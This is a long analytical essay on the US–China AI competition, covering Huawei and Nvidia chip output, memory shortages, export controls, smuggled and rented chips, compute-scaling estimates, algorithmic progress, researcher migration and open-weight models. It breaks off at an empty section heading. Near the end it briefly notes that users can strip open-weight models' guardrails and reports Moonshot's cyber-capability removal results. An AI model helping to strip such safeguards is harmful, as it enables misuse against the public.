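Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Nvidia's chips are more powerful, so its output comes to 23 million H100-equivalents, 26 times Huawei's 880,000. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as an H100. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as many as the Ascend 950, and Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to reach 17.5 times next year.

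Huawei is short of good manufacturing equipment because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, out of China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

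High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, is an even tighter limit at present. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, but Epoch expects these to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the chips Huawei makes this year will use Chinese HBM, and half of its output will use a slower kind of memory.

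Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could produce only about 1/200 as much computing power as Nvidia this year, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch expects China's memory shortage to ease quickly while its chips fall further behind. In 2028, it expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total lead of about 100 times. Epoch calculates that even if Chinese memory makers expand very fast, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

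Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and Huawei plans systems of 8,192. It has not yet published the measurements outsiders need to judge how well the largest ones will work.

### What does more compute buy?

A developer with more chips can train a larger model, train it on more data, or finish sooner. The number of calculations in a pretraining run is roughly

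training compute = 6 × active parameters × fragments of text,

where the active parameters are those the model uses for each fragment. LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, activates about 48 billion parameters and trained on 35 trillion fragments, so its training took about 10²⁵ calculations. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Kimi K3 took a little over twice as many, assuming the same amount of text.

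Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's best chips could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of Nvidia's GB300 chips could in theory do it in five days. China can therefore train such a model on its own chips, but an American developer with as many chips could train about ten in the same time.

However, the final pretraining run uses less than half of the compute that goes into producing a model, perhaps a fifth or less. The rest goes into testing designs and data on smaller models, and into the training that follows pretraining. Developers also use finished models to write training data for new ones. More compute allows more experiments and more of this data, and it lets a company run more copies of its model for customers and its own researchers.

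Huawei's chips come closer to Nvidia's in running finished models than in large training runs. Running a model depends heavily on how fast memory can supply data, and Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does about three times as much of this work as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, compared with eight to ten times as much in large training runs.

A rough calculation shows how long a lag America's sevenfold advantage should produce. Suppose both countries use the same methods and devote the same share of their compute to their best model. The follower can then match today's leading model once its effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) has grown sevenfold. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, and algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold, so effective compute grows about 7.5 times a year. This gives

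lag in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(7.5),

or almost 12 months for a ratio of seven.

Testers find that Chinese models lag American ones by only four to eight months. One likely reason is that most American compute doesn't go to frontier developers. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad and save some work by learning from American models. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a growing share of the world's chips, so their advantage over Chinese developers could increase even if each country's share stays the same. Once they have most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

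### Do developers with less compute converge?

Gundlach and colleagues argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that a developer with a fixed budget will eventually do almost as well as one whose spending keeps growing exponentially. They used a well-established regularity of training: a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as a small power of effective compute. The difference between a "meek" model and a frontier model is

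*A* × *C*(meek)^(−*α*) − *A* × *C*(frontier)^(−*α*),

where *C* is effective compute and *A* and *α* are constants, with *α* between 0 and 1. Better chips and methods make *C* grow for both. Both terms therefore shrink towards zero, and the difference between them eventually shrinks too.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a July reply from a group that includes the earlier paper's authors, showed that the conclusion depends on the measure of performance. By one standard estimate, a developer needs about 90 times as much compute to halve a model's error rate, which makes *α* about 0.15. The table applies this to an invented example in which two developers start with an error rate of 20 per cent. Better chips and methods multiply each developer's effective compute by four every year, and the leader also triples its spending every year.

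| Year | Follower's error rate | Leader's error rate | Difference in percentage points | Follower's errors per leader's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.44% | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 0.28% | 0.01% | 0.27 | 29 |

After 20 years, the two models will get practically the same percentage of tasks right, but the follower's will fail 29 times as often. That difference matters to someone who runs a model for millions of steps without checking them.

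Fogelson and colleagues call a measure meek if the gap between two developers' scores always shrinks to zero, even when one developer's compute grows exponentially faster than the other's. They prove that every measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, is meek. A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log *C*), which is itself extremely slow. The proof assumes that performance never falls as compute rises and that it grows reasonably smoothly. Epoch's capabilities index rises roughly linearly with log *C*, so on that scale the leader in the table would pull further ahead for ever.

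The value of extra compute depends on the task. A software engineer who checks an AI's work every few hours wants fewer mistakes in each stretch, and since a model can't exceed 100 per cent accuracy, extra compute eventually hardly matters. An engineer who wants to hand over ever longer jobs will always prefer the model with more compute. Followers should therefore be expected to reach any fixed ability, such as carrying out a particular kind of cyberattack, but more compute can remain valuable indefinitely in a contest where each side has to beat the other's AI.

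China's compute is also growing exponentially, so China isn't a meek developer in this sense. If the American compute advantage stayed at seven to one, the American error rate would stay about 26 per cent below the Chinese one under the same scaling rule. The difference in test scores would disappear as both countries' scores approached 100 per cent, but the difference on Epoch's index would remain.

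### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The Biden administration's rules of October 2022 barred sales to China of chips that exceeded set limits on computing power and on the speed of their connections to other chips. The rules also restricted tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips whose connections were just slow enough to be legal. The government tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had much less computing power but fast memory. The restrictions on HBM followed in December 2024.

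In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also reversed itself on the H20 chip, halting exports in April 2025 and allowing them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

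In December 2025, the White House cleared the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, for sale to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029.

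China bought far fewer H200 chips than that. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was Beijing's refusal of most deliveries. Chinese authorities let in the first chips in August, but each buyer had to keep most of its allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

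Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in its third quarter and then stopped, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November. Even at $20,000 each, half the price Epoch assumes for a B300, those sales would amount to only 120,000 chips.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers also obtained American chips without licences. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute.

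Trade records provide some of the evidence that restricted chips are being smuggled to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Such mismatches are common in trade statistics, and the category includes ordinary servers that are legal to sell. The prices are stronger evidence. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculated an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per server on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes, a price that only AI servers reach. They believe that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, almost nine times the power capacity of Horinger, but much of the data behind that figure is private.

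Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also generally rent restricted chips abroad, because the law controlled where chips went more than who used them. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Nvidia chips, possibly in data centres outside China. It does not describe the signs, so the claim is hard to assess.

The Commerce Department closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold corresponds to about 750 H100s, less than a hundredth of Horinger's capacity, and linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires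 licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

As of early December 2026, the rule is in force, but its main effects are still to come. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January. The rule also leaves gaps. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

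### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

The lag between Chinese and American models can't settle whether the American advantage in chips and data centres secures the lead, because in Gan's equations the lag barely changes when China's own research slows. The experience of individual developers is more informative.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips. According to Epoch, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. In a leaked conversation with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham finds this ratio reasonable for running models but too generous to Huawei for training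 them.

Meituan had more success. It says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without restarting from an earlier point. Its engineers found that memory was the main bottleneck and designed the model and the network around that limit. Cunningham judges the account plausible but notes that LongCat is much weaker than the best models. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

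In January 2026, while Chinese models appeared to be closing in on American ones, several Chinese executives played down hopes of overtaking the United States and cited a shortage of compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

The controls have therefore made Chinese models slower and more expensive to build, and have forced developers to design around weaker hardware, but they haven't stopped China from building strong models. Their full effect has not yet been seen, because smuggled chips, rented chips and stockpiled memory weakened them for four years. The stockpile is now running out and the new rule on rented chips is in force, so 2027 should be harder for Chinese developers than any year since 2022.

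### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that export restrictions push China towards self-reliance and deprive American companies of a huge market. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, wrote in 2025 that once Chinese customers rely on local suppliers and programmers have learned Huawei's software, Nvidia might not win those customers back even if Washington lifted every restriction.

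Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Shares in CXMT, China's leading memory maker, rose almost 500 per cent on the day it listed in 2026, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed a $7 billion supply agreement with it. Huawei's software could improve quickly once developers who have no alternative start reporting its faults.

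Beijing was subsidising chipmakers well before the American export controls of 2022, and it turned away most of the H200s that Washington offered. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep depending on better American ones. If so, lifting the controls would do little to weaken China's drive for self-reliance.

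Scenarios in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, show what would follow if Huang were right. They compare American compute with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including rented chips.

| American policy | US advantage in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking expands slowly | If it expands quickly |
|---|---|---|
| China may rent through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
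| Strict, well-enforced controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the United States a larger advantage in both columns. But if the controls themselves cause Chinese chipmaking to expand quickly, and it would otherwise expand slowly, the United States would have a fivefold advantage in 2030 under either policy. The controls would then increase its advantage only in the years before 2030. In 2027, the advantage would be 12 times with strict controls and seven times without them.

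By the rough formula above, an American advantage of three to 17 times corresponds to a lag of six and a half to 17 months. The formula gives almost twice the lag that testers find today, so the real lags are probably shorter. Even under the strictest policy in these scenarios, China could match each American model within a year or two.

China also has ways to retaliate. It has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). SemiAnalysis reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States had to resume chip sales to get China to restart shipments of crucial materials. Epoch estimates that, overall, China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply as the United States, but the threat of Chinese retaliation has already influenced American policy.

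### Electricity and the longer run

China adds electricity supply much faster than the United States does, and data centres need a lot of it. Cheap, plentiful power helps a country that has to use inefficient chips. Huawei's older Ascend 910C uses roughly three times as much energy as the new 950DT to produce the same amount of text, by Cunningham's estimate, while the 950DT is about as efficient as Nvidia's GB300.

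For now, China has too few chips to make much use of this advantage. Horinger draws 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than two gigawatts, which is about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Nvidia's 2026 output would need about 12 gigawatts even if its chips used only a quarter as much power for the same computing. An electricity shortage is therefore more likely to hold back the United States, where it could leave chips idle or push new data centres abroad. If China learns to make good chips in large numbers, it will be able to power them sooner than the United States could.

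Li Cheng, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, argued in a paper with two co-authors that Beijing could end American dominance in AI within 10 to 20 years, according to Chow in *US AI dominance vulnerable to China amid long-term ‘structural challenges’, scholar says*. The paper finds the United States far ahead in chips and data centres, and China clearly ahead in energy and in applying AI. It concludes that the American advantage will probably delay competitors in the short term but is unlikely to last.

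Li's range is a judgement that is hard to test, but it fits the evidence on chips. Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, and China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before then. After that, the American advantage in compute would depend on how quickly Chinese factories could use those machines to make working chips in large numbers. Soviet factories never managed the equivalent with computers, but they lacked China's commercial electronics industry and customers like ByteDance.

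## How do researchers and published methods carry know-how abroad?

A developer that can't get more chips can still get more out of the ones it has by using more efficient algorithms. Algorithms improve so quickly that a training run only the richest companies can afford today will be affordable for many others in a year or two, if they learn the better methods. They can do that by reading about the methods, hiring people who know them, or working them out themselves.

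### How fast methods improve

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 100 units of compute to train today will take about 33 in one year and 11 in two. Several estimates of the yearly improvement are close to threefold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached that figure from the falling price of running open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

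Some recent estimates are higher but very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho put the gain at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* drew lines through the models that had reached each level of ability with the least compute. Ho distrusts such lines because each rests on a handful of models, and a few imply gains of 30,000-fold a year. Companies also rarely disclose their compute. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false.

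The calculated American lead depends heavily on which estimate is used. The last column below repeats the earlier rough calculation of the lag that a sevenfold advantage in compute should produce, still assuming that computing power grows 2.5 times a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Lag from a sevenfold compute advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 25 units | 14½ months |
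| 3 times | 11 units | almost 12 months |
| 10 times | 1 unit | 7 months |
| 50 times | 0.04 units | 5 months |

A threefold gain implies a longer lag than the four to eight months testers find, while Ho's tenfold gain is consistent with that range. But Ho counts training on a stronger model's outputs as part of the gain, so this match doesn't show that China could keep up without copying. The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers learn of each improvement at the same time as American developers.

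### Methods that work best at large scale

Much of the gain in training efficiency may be available only to developers with a lot of compute. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that training language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models, removed one innovation at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Together, the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Even with estimates from other papers for what they could not test, such as better data, the total gain for models this small was less than 100-fold.

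The researchers then compared two designs at a series of sizes: the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Epoch AI reports a 6.3-fold advantage in a tiny run and a 26-fold advantage in a run 30 times larger. If that trend continued up to the training runs of 2023, the advantage would be 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the three gives a total of about 3,360.

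Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017 and a better rule for balancing model size against training data in 2022, so followers have long had both. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what analysts count as new know-how each year comes from using these old, public ideas in larger runs. Mixture-of-experts designs, for instance, roughly halve the compute that an ordinary transformer needs, whatever its size. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models therefore shows only a one-time gain over ordinary transformers, but it seems to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, an older design, because the transformer's advantage over them grows with scale.

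The results also suggest that a shared method can help the leader more than the follower. The transformer's advantage became four times larger when compute increased thirtyfold. At that rate, a developer with seven times its rival's compute would get a little over twice the efficiency gain from the same published idea.

That holds only if the next important method behaves like the transformer, and even the evidence about the transformer is thin. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large runs as settled, but Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their experiments to runs more than 100,000 times larger. Their study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho, writing in February 2026, points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

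### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separated two effects of greater efficiency. They write a model's performance as

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment)),

where *f*ₕ converts money into computation and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance. As chips and methods improve, both functions rise.

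The access effect makes any given level of performance cheaper to reach. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets developers train a better model on the same budget, which helps the biggest spender too.

Suppose the leader has 700 units of compute, the follower has 100, and neither buys more. If efficiency triples every year, the follower will be able to build the leader's current model after 21 months. By then the leader's 700 units will do what 4,900 would do today, so the leader will still reach each new capability first, even though every capability spreads.

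This assumes that both sides learn new methods at the same time. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to do better than this assumption implies, because they employ many talented researchers, can keep their discoveries private and have historically increased their spending faster than others. But the leader's advantage shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling.

The same rough method can be used to estimate the value of secrecy. If American developers kept every new method to themselves for six months, a threefold yearly gain would make their compute worth 1.7 times as much relative to China's, and a tenfold gain 3.2 times. With a sevenfold American advantage in chips, that would lengthen China's lag by three to four months. The increase is less than six months because some of China's progress comes from adding chips, which keeping methods secret would not slow.

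### DeepSeek R1

In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company said reinforcement learning had produced this ability, and its charts showed accuracy rising with more training and more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from ordinary to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

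DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. The company already had most of the components. Its V3 model, released in December, served as the base, and it had published two methods of its own in 2024. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data a model stores about text it has already processed, so the model needs less memory to generate text. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) lets reinforcement learning run with less computing power.

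The usual approach to reinforcement learning needed a second large model to predict how well each attempt would do. GRPO does without one by comparing attempts at the same problem with each other:

advantage of an attempt = (its score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and four of 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt.

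R1 demonstrated that a simple version of this works. DeepSeek's paper describes a first model, R1-Zero, that learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, with no human examples of reasoning. During training, its score on an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek made R1 by adding several thousand worked examples and further rounds of training. The paper also lists approaches that failed, which rivals could skip.

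In his article for the Modern War Institute, Dotterrer says DeepSeek built R1 by recombining techniques from Western research while short of compute. That is fair for the broad ideas, but DeepSeek itself developed GRPO and the memory-saving design. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used to train o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

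DeepSeek and Moonshot both worked out what OpenAI had done, and they presented their reasoning models, R1 and Kimi k1.5, in the same week. Others then built on R1. In March 2025 Yu and colleagues, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reported in *DAPO* that their first attempt with GRPO had scored only 30 per cent on the same mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent from the same starting model. They suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details. After making several changes of their own, they reached 50 per cent in half as many training steps, and they published their code and data. So a well-equipped team needed about two months to overtake DeepSeek's result, and much of the work went into what the R1 paper had not explained.

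SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the same cycle in each era of language models. One company jumps ahead with a new idea, then others identify the key advance and close the gap. Much of what helps them is knowing that the idea works, as was the case with the atomic bomb. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information.

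### Who still publishes?

American companies now publish much less about their best models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method from the technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models.

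China leads the world in AI papers and citations, and it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to Stanford HAI. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reported that mainland China and Hong Kong together had more than half of the papers at one leading conference in 2026, while the United States had about 32 per cent. Much of this research comes from universities and has little to do with frontier models, but DeepSeek has kept publishing papers on its main models, up to V4 in April 2026.

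Chinese openness has limits too. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models worldwide in 2025, 30 of them Chinese, but only four of the 95 came with open-source training code. R1 came with weights and a paper but without its training data or code. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases.

If this pattern continues, published research will help the United States at least as much as China. American developers can read DeepSeek's papers for free and apply the methods with more chips, while sharing less in return. Epoch AI similarly argues that know-how flows in both directions, so it can't by itself make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

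### Where leading researchers train and work

As companies publish less, more of their know-how can leave only through departing staff or theft. The best-known figures on where researchers work come from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank that classified authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The share working at American institutions fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 per cent to 28 per cent.

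Half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019, according to figures from The Economist reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. These counts probably understate American strength at the frontier because they leave out people whose employers no longer let them publish.

Two counts of AI researchers put different countries first, but they are compatible because one leaves out China. Stanford HAI reports that the United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers, with 220,520 on its list, but the firm behind these numbers tracks researchers outside China, according to ThePrint. City AM cites another firm, Digital Science, which finds more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined.

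American laboratories depend heavily on people from China. The share of leading researchers at American institutions who took their first degree in China rose from 27 per cent in 2019 to 38 per cent in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

Most of the Chinese-origin researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 of them from the 2019 conference sample who were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Pay is probably one reason. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

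The few who return can have a large influence. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Two others took senior posts at large Chinese technology companies. More recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist.

### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers?

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, April 2025) traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five main papers. Only 24 per cent had ever held an American affiliation, and most of those had spent just one year in the United States. Zegart and Johnston's update, which the Hoover Institution published in June 2026, covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5 per cent) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions.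 The same was true of ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers.

Johnston and Zegart conclude that China now trains frontier researchers at scale without American help. The current share of researchers with purely Chinese careers supports that conclusion, but the trend does not, because the share has slipped from 55.2 per cent. Of the 271 researchers, 80 (about 30 per cent) now have an American affiliation somewhere in their record, and those 80 are the most cited group.

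The update reports that 70 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, whereas 87 per cent of Sheehan and Zhuang's sample stayed in America. These figures are compatible because Sheehan and Zhuang tracked people who were already working in America, while the update covers people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. Neither study can show what share of all Chinese graduates of American universities go home.

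### Visas and the missing arrivals

For the United States, the larger change is in how many researchers arrive. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017 and by 80 per cent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI. This implies that arrivals a year earlier were still a little over half their 2017 level. Fortune (2026) reports that more people still arrive than leave. Part of the fall may be due to recent moves that haven't yet shown up in the data. The data could also miss some arrivals from China if the firm that supplies it doesn't follow researchers there.

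American visa policy has been discouraging and hard to predict. Sheehan and Zhuang describe how, from 2018, officials delayed visa renewals for Chinese students and discussed banning the students altogether, while prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", but by August President Trump was saying 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. In September Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers.

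Visas are only part of the explanation. Ten years ago, Chinese graduates who wanted to work at the frontier had few places to do so at home, but now they can join DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that American universities and companies have gained a great deal from Chinese students, many of whom stayed, and that keeping them out would weaken the United States more than China.

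### What is written down and what isn't

The broad ideas behind frontier models, such as transformers, mixture-of-experts designs and GRPO, are almost all public or soon become so. Papers mostly leave out details of the training data. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The models were tiny, and larger ones may be less sensitive to data quality. Still, if data matters nearly this much at the frontier, companies are withholding some of their most valuable knowledge.

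Yu and colleagues found that papers also leave out many of the settings and small fixes that make a method work. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with an older training procedure, though other researchers had identified settings that made it work almost as well as the modern one. A researcher who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work and a lot of compute. Without such people, a developer trying to catch up has to repeat the experiments, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

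But researchers can also develop this know-how at home. The 31 authors who appear on all of DeepSeek's papers have worked on its models together for years, and a third of them have no recorded affiliation outside China. Keeping Chinese researchers out of American laboratories therefore wouldn't stop China from acquiring the know-how, though it might slow the spread of particular secrets.

Dotterrer argues that individual discoverers matter less than they used to, because a brilliant insight will be public within months wherever it comes from. That was truer when American laboratories published more, and it overlooks that the United States stays ahead by making new advances to replace the ones its rivals copy. Chinese-born researchers have made many of those advances. Ten of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed went to China in six years. If arrivals really have fallen by 80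 per cent in a single year, that drop threatens the American lead more than the departure of the few who go home.

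## What do open-weight models do to a lead?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it right away, whereas a rival that learns a method from a paper or a new recruit still has to build the model. When Meta published Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, it matched the best closed American model on Epoch AI's index, while the best Chinese model was almost five points behind. Any Chinese company with enough chips could then use a frontier model, though none had built one.

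### What a download contains

An open-weight release usually consists of the weights, a small program for running them and a technical report. A rival gets the finished capability at once and can train the model further for its own purposes, which costs far less than starting with pretraining. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, said it had trained its own coding model, Composer 2, but according to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, it had adapted Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

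Most open-weight releases leave out the training data, the training code and any account of failed experiments. A rival with only the weights can improve that model, but it has to work out for itself how to build the next one. It also needs its own chips to run the model.

Outsiders can improve a published model considerably. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 models that outsiders had derived from such releases. They used six benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and following instructions. Among models of similar size, the best derived models repeatedly matched or beat the best official ones, most clearly among small models. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the outsiders did, because the best of 1,792 scores on a public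 test will partly reflect luck or training for the test. Even so, a developer that publishes a model can't be sure how capable outsiders will make it.

### Why nobody can recall a release

A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, and anyone who has it can copy it any number of times. The developer can't see what people do with it, correct a fault in every copy, or switch it off.

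A government order can lead to a closed model being disabled worldwide, but no order could do that to an open-weight model such as Llama or Kimi. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

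Users can also remove an open-weight model's guardrails with minimal effort, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Moonshot tried to get around this by removing material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent and the older Kimi K3 33.3 per cent. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and someone with suitable data might be able to restore what was lost.

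### From Llama to Qwen

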